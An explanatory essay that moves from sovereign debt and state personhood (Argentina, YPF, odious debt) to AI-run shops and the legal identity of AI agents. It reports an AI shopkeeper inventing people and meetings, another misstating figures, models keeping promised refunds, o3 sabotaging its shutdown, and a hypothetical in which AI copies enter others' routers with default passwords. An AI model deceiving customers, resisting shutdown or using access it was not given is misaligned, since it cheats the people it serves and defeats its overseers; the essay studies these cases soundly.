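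Older evidence counts against Bulow and Rogoff. In the early 1840s eight American states and the territory of Florida defaulted, largely on debts to British investors, who couldn't sue them or single out one state's trade for retaliation. Most of the states eventually resumed payment. The economist William English argued in 1996 that they did so to be able to borrow again.

Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, accept that the threat of losing credit is not enough by itself, but deny that creditors need direct penalties. A government also deals with workers, investors, allies and others. If it cheats its lenders, these others may stop trusting it too, and a Swiss bank account will not win them back. Suppose their trust is worth 3 a year to the country. At the same discount rate, losing it for good would cost 27, enough to support a repayment of up to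 that amount. This works only if the benefit lasts. If it will dwindle away, the country will default once too little remains, and lenders who expect this won't lend even before then.

Default can also hurt a country's own citizens, whose banks and pension funds often own its bonds. A government willing to default on foreigners may be unable to do so without ruining some of its voters. Cruces and Samples note that Argentina's crisis pushed unemployment above 20% and half the population below the poverty line. It is hard to separate the effects of the default from those of the slump that caused it.

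### Promises that governments later prefer to break

The Mindanao savers wanted to spend money they had planned to keep. A government can face a similar conflict without weakness of will. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using the example of houses on a flood plain.

Suppose living on a flood plain is worth 20 more to a group of families than living elsewhere. A flood would destroy houses worth 80, and a levee to prevent this would cost taxpayers 50. The best policy is to announce that there will never be a levee, so that nobody builds there. But once the houses exist, it makes sense to spend 50 to save 80. The families know this and build, the government puts up the levee, and the country is 30 worse off. The no-levee policy is time-inconsistent because it was best only as a way to keep people from moving to the plain, and it can't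 do that once they have moved in.

Promises to investors have the same structure. In 1993 Argentina sold most of the oil company YPF to private shareholders. YPF's bylaws said that if the government ever took back 49% of the company, it would have to offer to buy everyone else's shares at above the market price. Argentina raised more than $1.1 billion from the shares it sold in New York alone. In 2012 Kirchner's government took 51% of YPF from its largest owner, the Spanish company Repsol. It later paid Repsol $5 billion but made the other shareholders no offer. A deputy minister, Axel Kicillof, told the Senate that the requirement was a "bear trap" and that respecting the bylaws would be "stupid". Under the bylaws, shares acquired without making the required offer also lost their votes, but the government voted with them anyway.

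The Petersen companies, which had borrowed heavily to buy a quarter of YPF, went bankrupt. Burford Capital, a firm that finances lawsuits, paid €15 million for 70% of any proceeds from their claim against Argentina. In 2023 a New York judge awarded Petersen and another shareholder $16.1 billion, about 45% of Argentina's national budget for 2024.

The Second Circuit appeals court overturned the award in March 2026 by two votes to one (*Petersen Energía Inversora et al. v. Argentine Republic*, 2026). Nobody disputed that Argentina had broken the bylaws after, in the majority's words, "tying its own hands". But the majority held that, under Argentine law, bylaws are rules for running a company and do not let one shareholder sue another for damages. It also held that Argentina's expropriation law bars third-party lawsuits that would impede an expropriation. It cited a 1975 case in which Argentina's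 Supreme Court refused to enforce a contract that required a city to give five years' notice before expropriating an electricity company. The Argentine court had said that such a promise would restrict the state's freedom to decide when the public interest required a takeover. On this view, a government cannot sign away its successors' power to expropriate, though they must still compensate the owner.

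The trial judge formally cancelled the award in October, according to MercoPress' *Argentina awaits the Supreme Court after the YPF case is closed* (2026). The shareholders have asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, and on 2 December Argentina asked it not to. Perfil's *Argentina le pidió a la Corte de EE.UU. que no revise el* (2026) reports that Burford has also filed a $14.4 billion claim with the World Bank's arbitration centre, where cases usually take five to ten years.

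Argentina has so far paid billions for breaking its promise to the holdouts and nothing for breaking its promise to Petersen. New York judges heard both cases, but New York law governed the holdouts' bonds and Argentine law governed the bylaws. The savers in Mindanao made their promises binding by giving a bank control of their money. Argentina did something similar when it borrowed under foreign law and paid through foreign banks, but it kept control when it made promises under its own law.

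### Can a constitution hold the key?

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign's own laws can't bind it, because whoever can bind himself can also release himself. Argentina's Lock Law is an example, since the country's Congress passed it, suspended it and then repealed it.

Douglass North and Barry Weingast replied to this kind of argument in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). They argued that the English Crown could borrow more after the revolution of 1688 because it had less power to cheat its lenders. Charles II had stopped repaying his bankers in 1672, and they could do little about it. After the revolution, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or alter the terms of a loan, and many members of Parliament had lent it money or had friends who had. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest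 rate it paid fell from as much as 14% in the 1690s to about 3% in the 1730s.

Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later found that British interest rates stayed high for decades after 1688 and rose and fell with the country's wars. David Stasavage argued that lenders felt safe mainly when the Whigs, the party closest to them, were in control. If Stasavage is right, dividing power protects creditors only when somebody with a veto wants to pay them. Argentina's elected Congress also has a veto, but its members applauded when the interim president announced the default in 2001, and large majorities voted for the takeover of YPF.

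A rule can also bind a government so tightly that the government abandons it in the first big emergency. In 1991, after years of runaway inflation, Argentina guaranteed by law that anyone could exchange a peso for a dollar, and allowed itself to print only as many pesos as its reserves could support. This ended the inflation. But when a recession began in the late 1990s, the government could neither devalue the currency nor print money to cover its deficits, so it borrowed until nobody would lend to it. It then defaulted, and soon afterwards it abandoned the guarantee.

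### Is a state a person?

One Argentine government sold YPF, another took it back, and a third is now defending the lawsuit. Anyone who says that the same debtor did all three assumes that something lasts when governments change.

Hobbes explained this through representation. A crowd becomes one person when its members authorise somebody to speak and act for all of them. They need not agree about anything, as long as they have a single representative. Even a bridge or a hospital can be a person in this sense, if an overseer acts on its behalf. Representatives die, so a state also needs a rule of succession, which Hobbes called an "artificial eternity". On this account, the state is something like a legal person and doesn't need to have a mind.

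The political scientist Alexander Wendt wrote in 1999 that "states are people too", and in *The State as Person in International Theory* (2004) he argued that this is more than a figure of speech. He claimed that states have beliefs and goals that we can't reduce to those of their citizens, and he compared states to ant colonies, which behave in some ways like single organisms. He also took seriously the idea that a state might have a kind of collective consciousness, although he thought this was the weakest part of his case. Colin Wight objected that only people act, and that the state is a structure that gives some of them power to act in its name. Sean Fleming has since drawn on Hobbes to argue that we can hold a state to its debts because its representatives had the authority to borrow on its behalf, whether or not the state has beliefs.

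Fleming's account explains who owes the money, but an agent must also have goals that explain what it does. The evidence that Argentina has such goals is mixed. President Javier Milei, a champion of free markets, has condemned the takeover of YPF, yet his lawyers oppose the shareholders just as Kirchner's did. His opinions alone might have suggested that he would settle, so the assumption that Argentina wanted to keep its $16 billion was a better guide to what he did. Wight could answer that no president wants to find that much money, so Milei's own interests explain his behaviour. But Milei himself promised the shareholders nothing, and he has a reason to fight their claim only because it is against the state he now represents.

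By contrast, Argentina refused to pay the holdouts under Kirchner and paid them under Macri, and the change of president explains this better than any lasting goal of the state. States seem to be agents to varying degrees. Argentina has held to some aims, such as keeping YPF, through several changes of government, but its policy towards its creditors has often lasted only as long as the majority behind it.

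### When a new regime owes old debts

In February 1918 the Bolsheviks, who had seized power in Russia three months earlier, cancelled the state's foreign loans. More than a million French people owned Russian bonds. The new government said the debts belonged to the landlords and capitalists who had run the old one. It could also point to a warning from December 1905, when a revolutionary workers' council in St Petersburg announced that the people would not repay loans the tsar took out while he was at war with them. The following April, French banks led a new loan to him of 2.25 billion francs.

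Most international lawyers reject the Bolsheviks' argument. They hold that even a revolution changes only the government, so the state still owes what it owed before. Otherwise every new regime could escape its debts by declaring itself a new state, and lenders would charge all governments more. The citizens also still have the railways that the loans paid for. The rule is less clear when a state breaks up. In the 1990s Russia took on the Soviet Union's foreign debts, and in return most of the other former republics gave up their claims to Soviet property abroad. Much as with the Hudson's Bay Company, which country had taken over the property and debts mattered more than which one counted as the old state. In 1997 Russia agreed to pay France $400 million to settle the tsarist claims, a small fraction of what the bondholders had lost.

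Sometimes a loan brings the citizens nothing. Federico Tinoco, who seized power in Costa Rica in 1917, took money from the Royal Bank of Canada shortly before fleeing the country in 1919. The next government refused to repay it. William Howard Taft, the Chief Justice of the United States, arbitrated the dispute in 1923. He accepted that Tinoco's government could in principle bind Costa Rica, despite the coup and although Britain had never recognised it. But the bank had known that the money was for Tinoco's own use abroad, so Taft ruled that Costa Rica did not owe it.

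In 1927 Alexander Sack, an exiled Russian jurist, described a wider class of debts he called odious. He argued that if a despot borrows for purposes that do not serve the nation, and the lenders know this, the debt is the despot's own and lapses when he loses power. In Hobbes's terms, the despot was not speaking for the nation when he borrowed, though Hobbes set no such limit on a sovereign's authority.

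Courts have rarely, if ever, cancelled a debt on Sack's grounds, and governments seldom invoke them. The generals who ruled Argentina from 1976 to 1983 killed thousands of their opponents and raised the country's foreign debt from about $8 billion to $45 billion. The elected government that followed took on the debt. In 2000 an Argentine judge found hundreds of irregularities in the generals' borrowing and sent his findings to Congress, which did not act on them.

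One reason for caution is that odious debt creates a time inconsistency of its own. Once a dictator has fallen, his successors gain by calling all his debts odious, including those that paid for hospitals. Lenders who expect this may refuse to lend even to decent governments that look shaky. To solve this, Seema Jayachandran and Michael Kremer proposed in *Odious Debt* (2006) that an independent body declare a regime odious while it is still in power, and that only loans made after the declaration be unenforceable. Lenders would know the rules in advance, and the regime would find it hard to borrow. But the body would have to decide while powerful countries might still be trading with the regime or selling it arms.

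## Shops run by AI systems

Since 2025 a few companies have given AI systems real money and customers and the job of running a shop at a profit, which tests how well the systems remember, plan and trade. Systems that run shops for months depend on written records in much the same way as a new president of Argentina, who can learn what the country owes from contracts and court files without remembering the negotiations.

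The best-known trial began in spring 2025 in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop consisting of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. They nicknamed the model Claudius.

### How the office shop worked

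A language model only produces text, so it needs a program around it to do anything else. The program gave Claudius its instructions and the latest messages, then carried out the commands it wrote in reply. Under its instructions, Claudius owned a vending business with an opening balance, had to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero.

If an employee asked for Dutch chocolate milk, the request reached Claudius through Slack, the office messaging system. Claudius could search the web for a supplier, email an order to a wholesaler, set a price at the checkout and tell the customer when to come back. It could also pay people at Andon Labs by the hour to fill the fridge. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler, though Claudius was not told this.

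Claudius also kept notes, for example on the shop's balance and expected cash flow, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. A context window is the maximum amount of text a model can process at once.

### Selling below cost

Claudius was good at finding suppliers but bad at setting prices. When a customer offered it $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind, though six cans cost $15 online. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free. When employees started asking for cubes of tungsten, a very heavy metal, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

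Claudius also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. A shop that does this has to mark up its goods by more than a third just to break even. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius praised the point and eventually announced it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Over about a month, the shop's value fell from roughly $1,000 to under $800.

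Gode and Sunder's random traders would have avoided some of these losses, because their program did not let them sell below cost. In the second phase of the trial, Claudius came closer to such a limit. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) explains that Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock. Claudius also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and could collect payment before ordering anything.

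Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 had replaced the original model, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the change of model. Anthropic counted the compulsory procedures among the most effective changes and compared them to institutional memory. As in the auction, the better results may reflect the rules more than the trader's ability.

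Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, but this helped less. The manager, a chief executive called Seymour Cash, set sales targets, and its approval was required for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also misstated the gap between revenue and the quarterly target by $63.55 in a message urging discipline. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

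Claudius and Cash were both ready to sign a contract on the January price of onions. The customer would buy 400 pounds of onions on the market. If they cost more than 65 cents a pound, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if they cost less, the customer would pay the shop. At 80 cents a pound, the shop would have owed 400 × $0.15 = $60. An employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the deal. Had the contract been legal, someone other than Claudius would have been liable for it, as a Roman owner was for the slave Stichus.

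### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an AI called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to open the shop and make a profit. It chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

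Luna failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day (SFist, 2026), and early on it ordered too many candles (Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders told reporters was unlikely (KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Customers had to order from Luna by telephone. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda; Luna apologised and said the shop didn't sell lollipops. The reporter found in September that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and that revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

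People disagree about how much of the shop Luna runs. Luna describes making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, in *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post published under Luna's name. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he did not want to leave the sales floor unattended. The clerk is probably the more reliable source on daily service, since Luna's post is also publicity for the shop. But he did not choose the stock or the prices, which Luna's goals and information help to explain.

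Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, managed by an AI called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona advertised jobs, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakery wholesalers. In about a month it spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that by November the café still made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the model cost as much to run as the café took in, or more.

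### What lasted from one day to the next

A human shopkeeper's memories, skills and bank card normally stay with the same person, but in an AI system they can be separated because different pieces of software hold them.

| What can persist | What it consists of | In these shops |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The text in the context window | Only in part, because older messages dropped out |
| Task | A job that continues across many conversations | For months, under one name |
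| Stored memories | Notes the system can look up later | Yes, though some were false and others went unread |
| Skills | Abilities held in the model's weights, or in written procedures | Mostly changed when people replaced the model or its instructions |
| Standing credentials | Accounts and permissions that stay open | Messaging and checkout controls for Claudius; email, a phone line and a card for Luna |

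The weights are the stored numbers that define a trained model, and nothing that happened in the office shop changed them. Claudius was therefore a little like K.C., who kept most of the facts he had learned before his accident but rarely retained new ones. When Anthropic upgraded the model, the shopkeeper immediately became more capable but kept the same name and job. Customers who judged it by its past performance faced the problem that Tadelis described, where someone new is operating under a familiar name.

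Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's odd purchases on its context window, saying that Mona "completely forgets" an old order once it drops out. Notes help only if the system reads them. Luna had written an attendance policy for its staff and then lost track of it. When one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna issued warnings and arranged training for months but went no further. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and decide whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

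The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a notebook can be part of somebody's memory. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he needs to know. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address as readily as other people recall it. They thought the notebook counted because Otto always had it with him, rarely acted without consulting it and trusted what was in it. By that standard, Luna's attendance policy would not count as part of its memory, because Luna needed someone else to tell it to look at the policy.

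Claudius relied on a record of something that never happened. On 31 March 2025, it described a conversation with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs named Sarah. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

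Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send Anthropic's security team a series of emails. It then realized that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting with security, which never took place, where it learned that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the staff and went back to running the shop. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

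For Locke, remembering an action made someone the person who had done it. But the AI shopkeeper Claudius had an account of signing a contract, which it could not have done without a body, so a record of past actions needs some independent check. False memories can also keep a project going, as when an invented meeting gave Claudius a reason to resume its job.

### Keeping to a plan

These systems can plan, since setting up a café or hiring a muralist takes many steps in the right order. They have more trouble keeping to a plan. Claudius, for example, decided to abolish its discount codes and then brought them back. On Bratman's account, the decision should have settled the matter until something relevant changed, but Claudius seems to have reopened it whenever a customer asked for a bargain. The procedures that Anthropic later imposed helped Claudius keep to its plans, somewhat as locked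 accounts helped savers in Mindanao keep to theirs.

Researchers can run the same simulated business many times, which makes it easier to find out why plans fail. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, tested models on a simulated vending machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if its orders had arrived when they had not, and so failed to stock the machine. It searched for a support team that did not exist, announced that the business was closing, and then sent an email complaining that the daily fees had continued. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and the context window filling up, so forgetting can't fully explain them.

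Andon Labs' follow-up test lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and finished with about $8,000 on average.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task in October. Each model ran 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan (about $5,600). The simulation based customer demand on a real company's sales records. The final score was the model's cash plus the purchase price of its unexpired stock. Buying 100 cans at 3 yuan each therefore left the score unchanged, but letting them expire reduced it by 300 yuan.

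Even a model that did nothing owed rent on the machines, which came to 20 × 4 = 80 yuan a day, or 14,400 yuan over the whole run. Sending someone to restock a machine cost 35 yuan, so a visit that led to ten more sales at a profit of 2 yuan each would lose 15 yuan. New stock took three days to reach the warehouse, and the models had to use their own sales to work out what customers wanted.

Four of the five models did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules for managing stock. They included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, though not Anthropic's larger models. All five could write in a notebook that was kept intact when the system condensed old conversations. Shi and colleagues found that the models attempted infeasible actions, managed their stock commitments badly and struggled to use feedback to improve their policies. The program that beat most of them had no more agency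 than a thermostat, so a model's score does not show whether it is an agent.

Starting a business may be harder still. Build Fast with AI (2026) reports a test by Bottleneck Labs in which seven models each received a computer, a bank account with $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything from a real customer, though many human founders would also have earned nothing in three days. Together the models spent $360 on purchases, and running them cost another $2,833.

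### Is there a preference behind the behaviour?

Dennett's test is whether we can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it wants something and acts sensibly to get it. Claudius's instructions were to make a profit, but assuming that it wanted profit would have predicted its discounts poorly. Anthropic suspects that training made it too eager to please. That better explains the discounts and the free tungsten cube, but not why Claudius didn't accept $100 for the Irn-Bru, which would have both pleased the customer and made money. Claudius may just have tended to write agreeable replies, whether or not it acted on them.

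Customers could also give these systems new aims. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a customer who asked a shopkeeping AI to include a trust score and a business score in every message. The AI then seemed to prioritize raising those scores far above making a profit, and offered him credit that amounted to a very bad loan.

Later models behaved differently. In the simulated business, where the instructions stressed making money, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then kept the money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that two later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, were also deceptive, that Opus 4.8 behaved better, and that Claude Fable 5 regressed. Any preference for pleasing customers therefore depends on the model and its instructions.

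Researchers have also looked for preferences by asking models to choose between outcomes. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025), using a list of 500 outcomes described in words. They showed a model two at a time, asked which it preferred and repeated the question with the options in the opposite order. They then looked for numbers that would reproduce the answers. Each outcome *x* got an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for some inconsistency. In their formula,

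probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If *x* has an average utility 1 higher than *y* and each has a variance of ½, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. A model that answered by tossing a coin would rank three outcomes in a circle, as Ann did with her drinks, a quarter of the time. For the largest models, the probability was below 1%. When models could answer more freely, some of the largest picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

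In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied whether language models hold the values of particular cultures. They tested whether a model's answers stay the same when the format of the question changes, whether its views on some issues predict its views on others, and whether instructions can reliably make it answer as a member of a given culture would. The answers were unstable in all three tests. The researchers also re-examined the ranking of lives by country and found that it depended heavily on denying the model a neutral option.

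The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mazeika and colleagues averaged many answers to questions in much the same form. If a model always picked whichever option came first, its answers would average out at 50%, and they would record it as indifferent. Averaging is a reasonable way to find a ranking, but it can hide how easily the wording sways a model. Yiting Chen and three co-authors had earlier reported a similar effect in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023). The OpenAI model they tested divided budgets more consistently than human participants did, but became less consistent when they presented the choices differently.

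People are sensitive to wording too, so sensitivity to wording does not by itself disqualify a model as an agent. Clara's ranking of particular events changed overnight, but one rule explained all the changes. If someone found a similar rule for how a model's choices vary with the question, it would make sense to call the model one agent with odd preferences. Until then, a ranking that fits one set of questions may not predict what the model will do when a customer asks for a discount.

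In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh warn that economists assume too much if they take an existing model of a market, relabel the buyers and sellers as AI systems and keep the conclusions. They point out that the evidence on whether such systems have coherent preferences is mixed, and that training may not give a system the goals its developers or users intended.

In the standard economic model, a principal who found that a manager gave away too much stock might offer the manager a share of the profits. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, had no wages to lose and nothing to spend a bonus on, and the targets set by Seymour Cash, its AI manager, did little to improve its work. Anthropic got better results by changing the instructions, the tools and eventually the model, which a shareholder can't do to a manager. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs now runs each business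 with a lead agent and several sub-agents for jobs such as purchasing and customer messages. An economist would therefore also have to decide which of these agents has the preferences.

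## Counting the agents in a group of AI copies

Andon Labs knows how many sub-agents run each of its shops, but Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a case in which nobody could count the agents. In 2030, Claude offers to speed up a slow home network, and when the user accepts, it makes seventeen copies of itself. Some copies measure the connection, while others consult a service built on a GPT model. A cluster of cheap Qwen models examines nearby routers, and Alexa, which manages the house, coordinates with them all. Twenty minutes later, Alexa reports that the connection could be 60% better.

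Three months later, two FBI agents knock at the door. The home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. Some AI had got in by trying the default passwords. The agents say this is a federal crime.

The user asks Claude to investigate. Claude finds that the Qwen models had consulted a mapping service called MeshBoost, and that an AI calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had authorised one of the routes. The Qwen models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running that build of Claude. A court has to decide how many AIs there were before it can hold one responsible.

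### Six candidates

All eighteen Claudes ran on the same model weights. If the weights are the agent, the eighteen Claudes and every other conversation using that model were one agent. Weights hold skills and general knowledge and stay the same from day to day, but they hold no memory of this job and can't plan, trade or promise anything until somebody runs them.

If we count by instance, there are eighteen Claudes. Each instance remembers what is in its context window, can make plans, and can buy things if it has access to money. But an instance that lasts twenty minutes cannot itself keep a promise due next month.

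A third candidate is the character that training produces, with its typical manner and values. Keeling and Street (2026) describe a dispute about whether such characters have minds. Jonathan Birch says they don't, because several models may produce the replies in one conversation, so no continuous mind corresponds to the character. In the abstract of a talk at Caltech, David Chalmers argues that users are talking to a "quasi-agent" tied to the memory of a particular conversation. The forum post *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* reports that he compares it to an online shopping cart, which persists even if no single machine holds it throughout, though a shopping cart has no goals. The character by itself has values that can guide a plan, but no memories, money or debts of its own.

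*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) defines an agent as a lasting system, larger than the model itself, that uses a model with memory, tools and a goal. A basic model turns a prompt into a response and retains nothing. Claudius, the office shopkeeper, was an agent in this sense and had four of the five properties, but no court would have held it to its promises.

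The remaining candidates are the whole group and the human owner. A group can plan and trade, and if its members keep shared records it can also remember, but it needs some way to reconcile their decisions. The owner has all five properties, but he did not know about the break-in, so his goals and information don't explain it.

| Candidate | Someone copies it | Two of them merge | Someone deletes one copy | A new model replaces the old one |
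|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The same numbers exist twice | Averaging them gives a third set | They survive in any other copy | They end, unless someone keeps the file |
| Instance | Two instances share a past, then diverge | One can only read the other's records | That instance ends | It ends, though another may take over its work |
| Character | It appears in more conversations | The result may resemble neither | It continues elsewhere | It survives if the new model behaves similarly |
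| System with memory | Two systems claim the same past and money | Their notes may conflict | The other carries on alone | It survives, as Claudius did |
| Group | It gets larger | It needs a joint way to decide | It can carry on without a member | It survives if the work is still coordinated |
| Owner | No change | No change | No change | No change |

Copying an AI system along with its memory actually produces the kind of division that Parfit imagined, in which surgeons turn one person into two. Both copies have an equally good claim to the original's past, but they can't both spend all of the original's money.

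If an agent is something whose own goals and information explain its behaviour, the number of agents depends on which behaviour we are explaining. The copies that measured the connection had one task and pooled their results, so we can reasonably treat them as one agent. The decision to approve a route may make sense only given what one particular build had been told, in which case that build is the agent. For work that lasts months, the best candidate is usually the system together with its memory, because it can still act on what happened before, even if its model is replaced.

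### Which human, and which AI?

Arbel and colleagues separate two problems a court would face. The first, thin identity, is connecting an AI's act to the human who should answer for it, much as banks must know who is behind an account. The second, thick identity, is identifying a lasting unit with coherent goals that the law can reward or punish directly.

Even thin identity is hard to establish, because people who might be liable have a reason to hide their connection to an AI, and starting another instance is far easier than stealing somebody's identity. Some lawyers think the law needs nothing beyond thin identity. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) conclude that attributing an AI's acts through the law of agency can serve the practical purposes of AI personhood while keeping humans responsible.

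Arbel and colleagues reply that punishing only an AI's owner would be like punishing only Walmart when an employee commits murder. Walmart should pay if it ordered the crime or could easily have prevented it. But Walmart often could not have known about the plan, whereas the employee knew and could have dropped it. People likewise use AI agents so that they don't have to check every decision. An AI that pursues goals already adjusts when something hinders them, so a penalty that sets back its goals should change what it does, even if it feels nothing.

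The penalty has to reach whatever has the goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing only one won't work either, so the law has to punish both.

To deter AI copies with fines, a court would have to know how the copies' interests combine, as well as whether they share them. Suppose one copy can gain 100 by breaking a rule, and a court will then fine the other copy 150. If each copy cares only about its own balance, the fine won't deter the first copy. If both care about their combined balance, it will, because together they would lose 50. If they share the goal of having at least one copy end up with 100, the fine again won't deter the first copy.

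Some evidence suggests that models can be sensitive to whether other copies of them exist. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often after reading that they were the only copy and would never run again. But the permanence of the shutdown, rather than the lack of other copies, may have caused the increase.

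More basically, today's systems may not have goals stable enough for a fine to influence them. Claudius already had a reason not to give away its stock, but gave it away anyway. Retraining might work better, but it raises the same problem of finding the right unit. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, partly to make them less inclined to avoid shutdown, but that won't reassure a model that is trying to preserve its current conversation.

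### A company with a digital key

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, to solve both problems. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it, an arrangement that a draft Delaware law also provides for. The A-corp would be a legal person. A public register would name its owners, who would normally have limited liability.

An A-corp would act through a secret digital key. Whoever held the master key could spend its money, sign its contracts and issue more limited keys to others. One copy of Claude might be allowed to inspect the network but not change it, while another could spend up to $100. A bank would check the key against the register and wouldn't need to know whether it had dealt with the same instance yesterday. The A-corp couldn't escape a contract by blaming a disobedient copy, because the law would recognise only the A-corp.

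This would make it much easier to trace a purchase from MeshBoost. Whether it would solve the break-in is less clear, because anyone who knows a router's default password can log in without a company's key. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough, and want the law to require AI agents to register and businesses to check their credentials. But an AI that is breaking the law has a reason not to present its credentials.

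The proposed solution to thick identity relies on self-interest. Any AI with a goal needs resources, above all computing power, and the A-corp would hold these resources. The keyholder would therefore give broad powers only to systems it expected to share its goals.

Suppose one Claude wants to book its user a flight to Istanbul, and another wants to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it might at first let the second book only the car to the airport, then give it more authority as it proved reliable. The second might accept because it can do nothing without resources. Keyholders that trusted the wrong systems would lose their money to them, and their A-corps would fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corps that survive to behave as coherent agents, and call A-corps "markets for personal identity".

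### Does scarcity produce one will?

Scarcity can also set copies against each other. Suppose two copies share a budget of 100, and each wants to be the one that helps the user. If both spend it carefully, it grows to 120 and each gets 60. If only one grabs the budget, it gets 100 and the other gets nothing. If both grab, each gets 50. Grabbing is better for each copy whatever the other does, so both grab, and each ends up with 50 instead of 60. Halving the budget halves all these numbers but leaves the incentive to grab unchanged.

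Arbel and colleagues foresee this conflict, and expect a Claude that cares about its own success to keep the master key from its copies. That would work, but the A-corp's unity would then come from the key, because the A-corp does what the keyholder wants. Pettit's workers could have avoided contradictions in a similar way, by letting one of them decide everything. This is less secure with software, since copying the keyholder and its memory may also copy the key, unless separate hardware protects it.

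The keyholder must also care what happens to the A-corp later. A fine that arrives after three months does little to deter an instance that needed only twenty minutes to finish its task. Kreps's short-term owners could sell the firm's name, but a temporary instance can't expect such a sale. The argument works better for a system with a long-term job, such as managing a warehouse.

Selection also does not always remove badly organised businesses. Andon Market stayed open despite its losses. An owner may support a losing business for publicity or research, and a coherent business can fail because its customers move away. Some A-corps might survive by hiding money from the people they have harmed. Arbel and colleagues admit that AI managers will make mistakes, that instances may care about their own survival as well as the A-corp's, and that a human owner may take out the A-corp's assets and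 close it.

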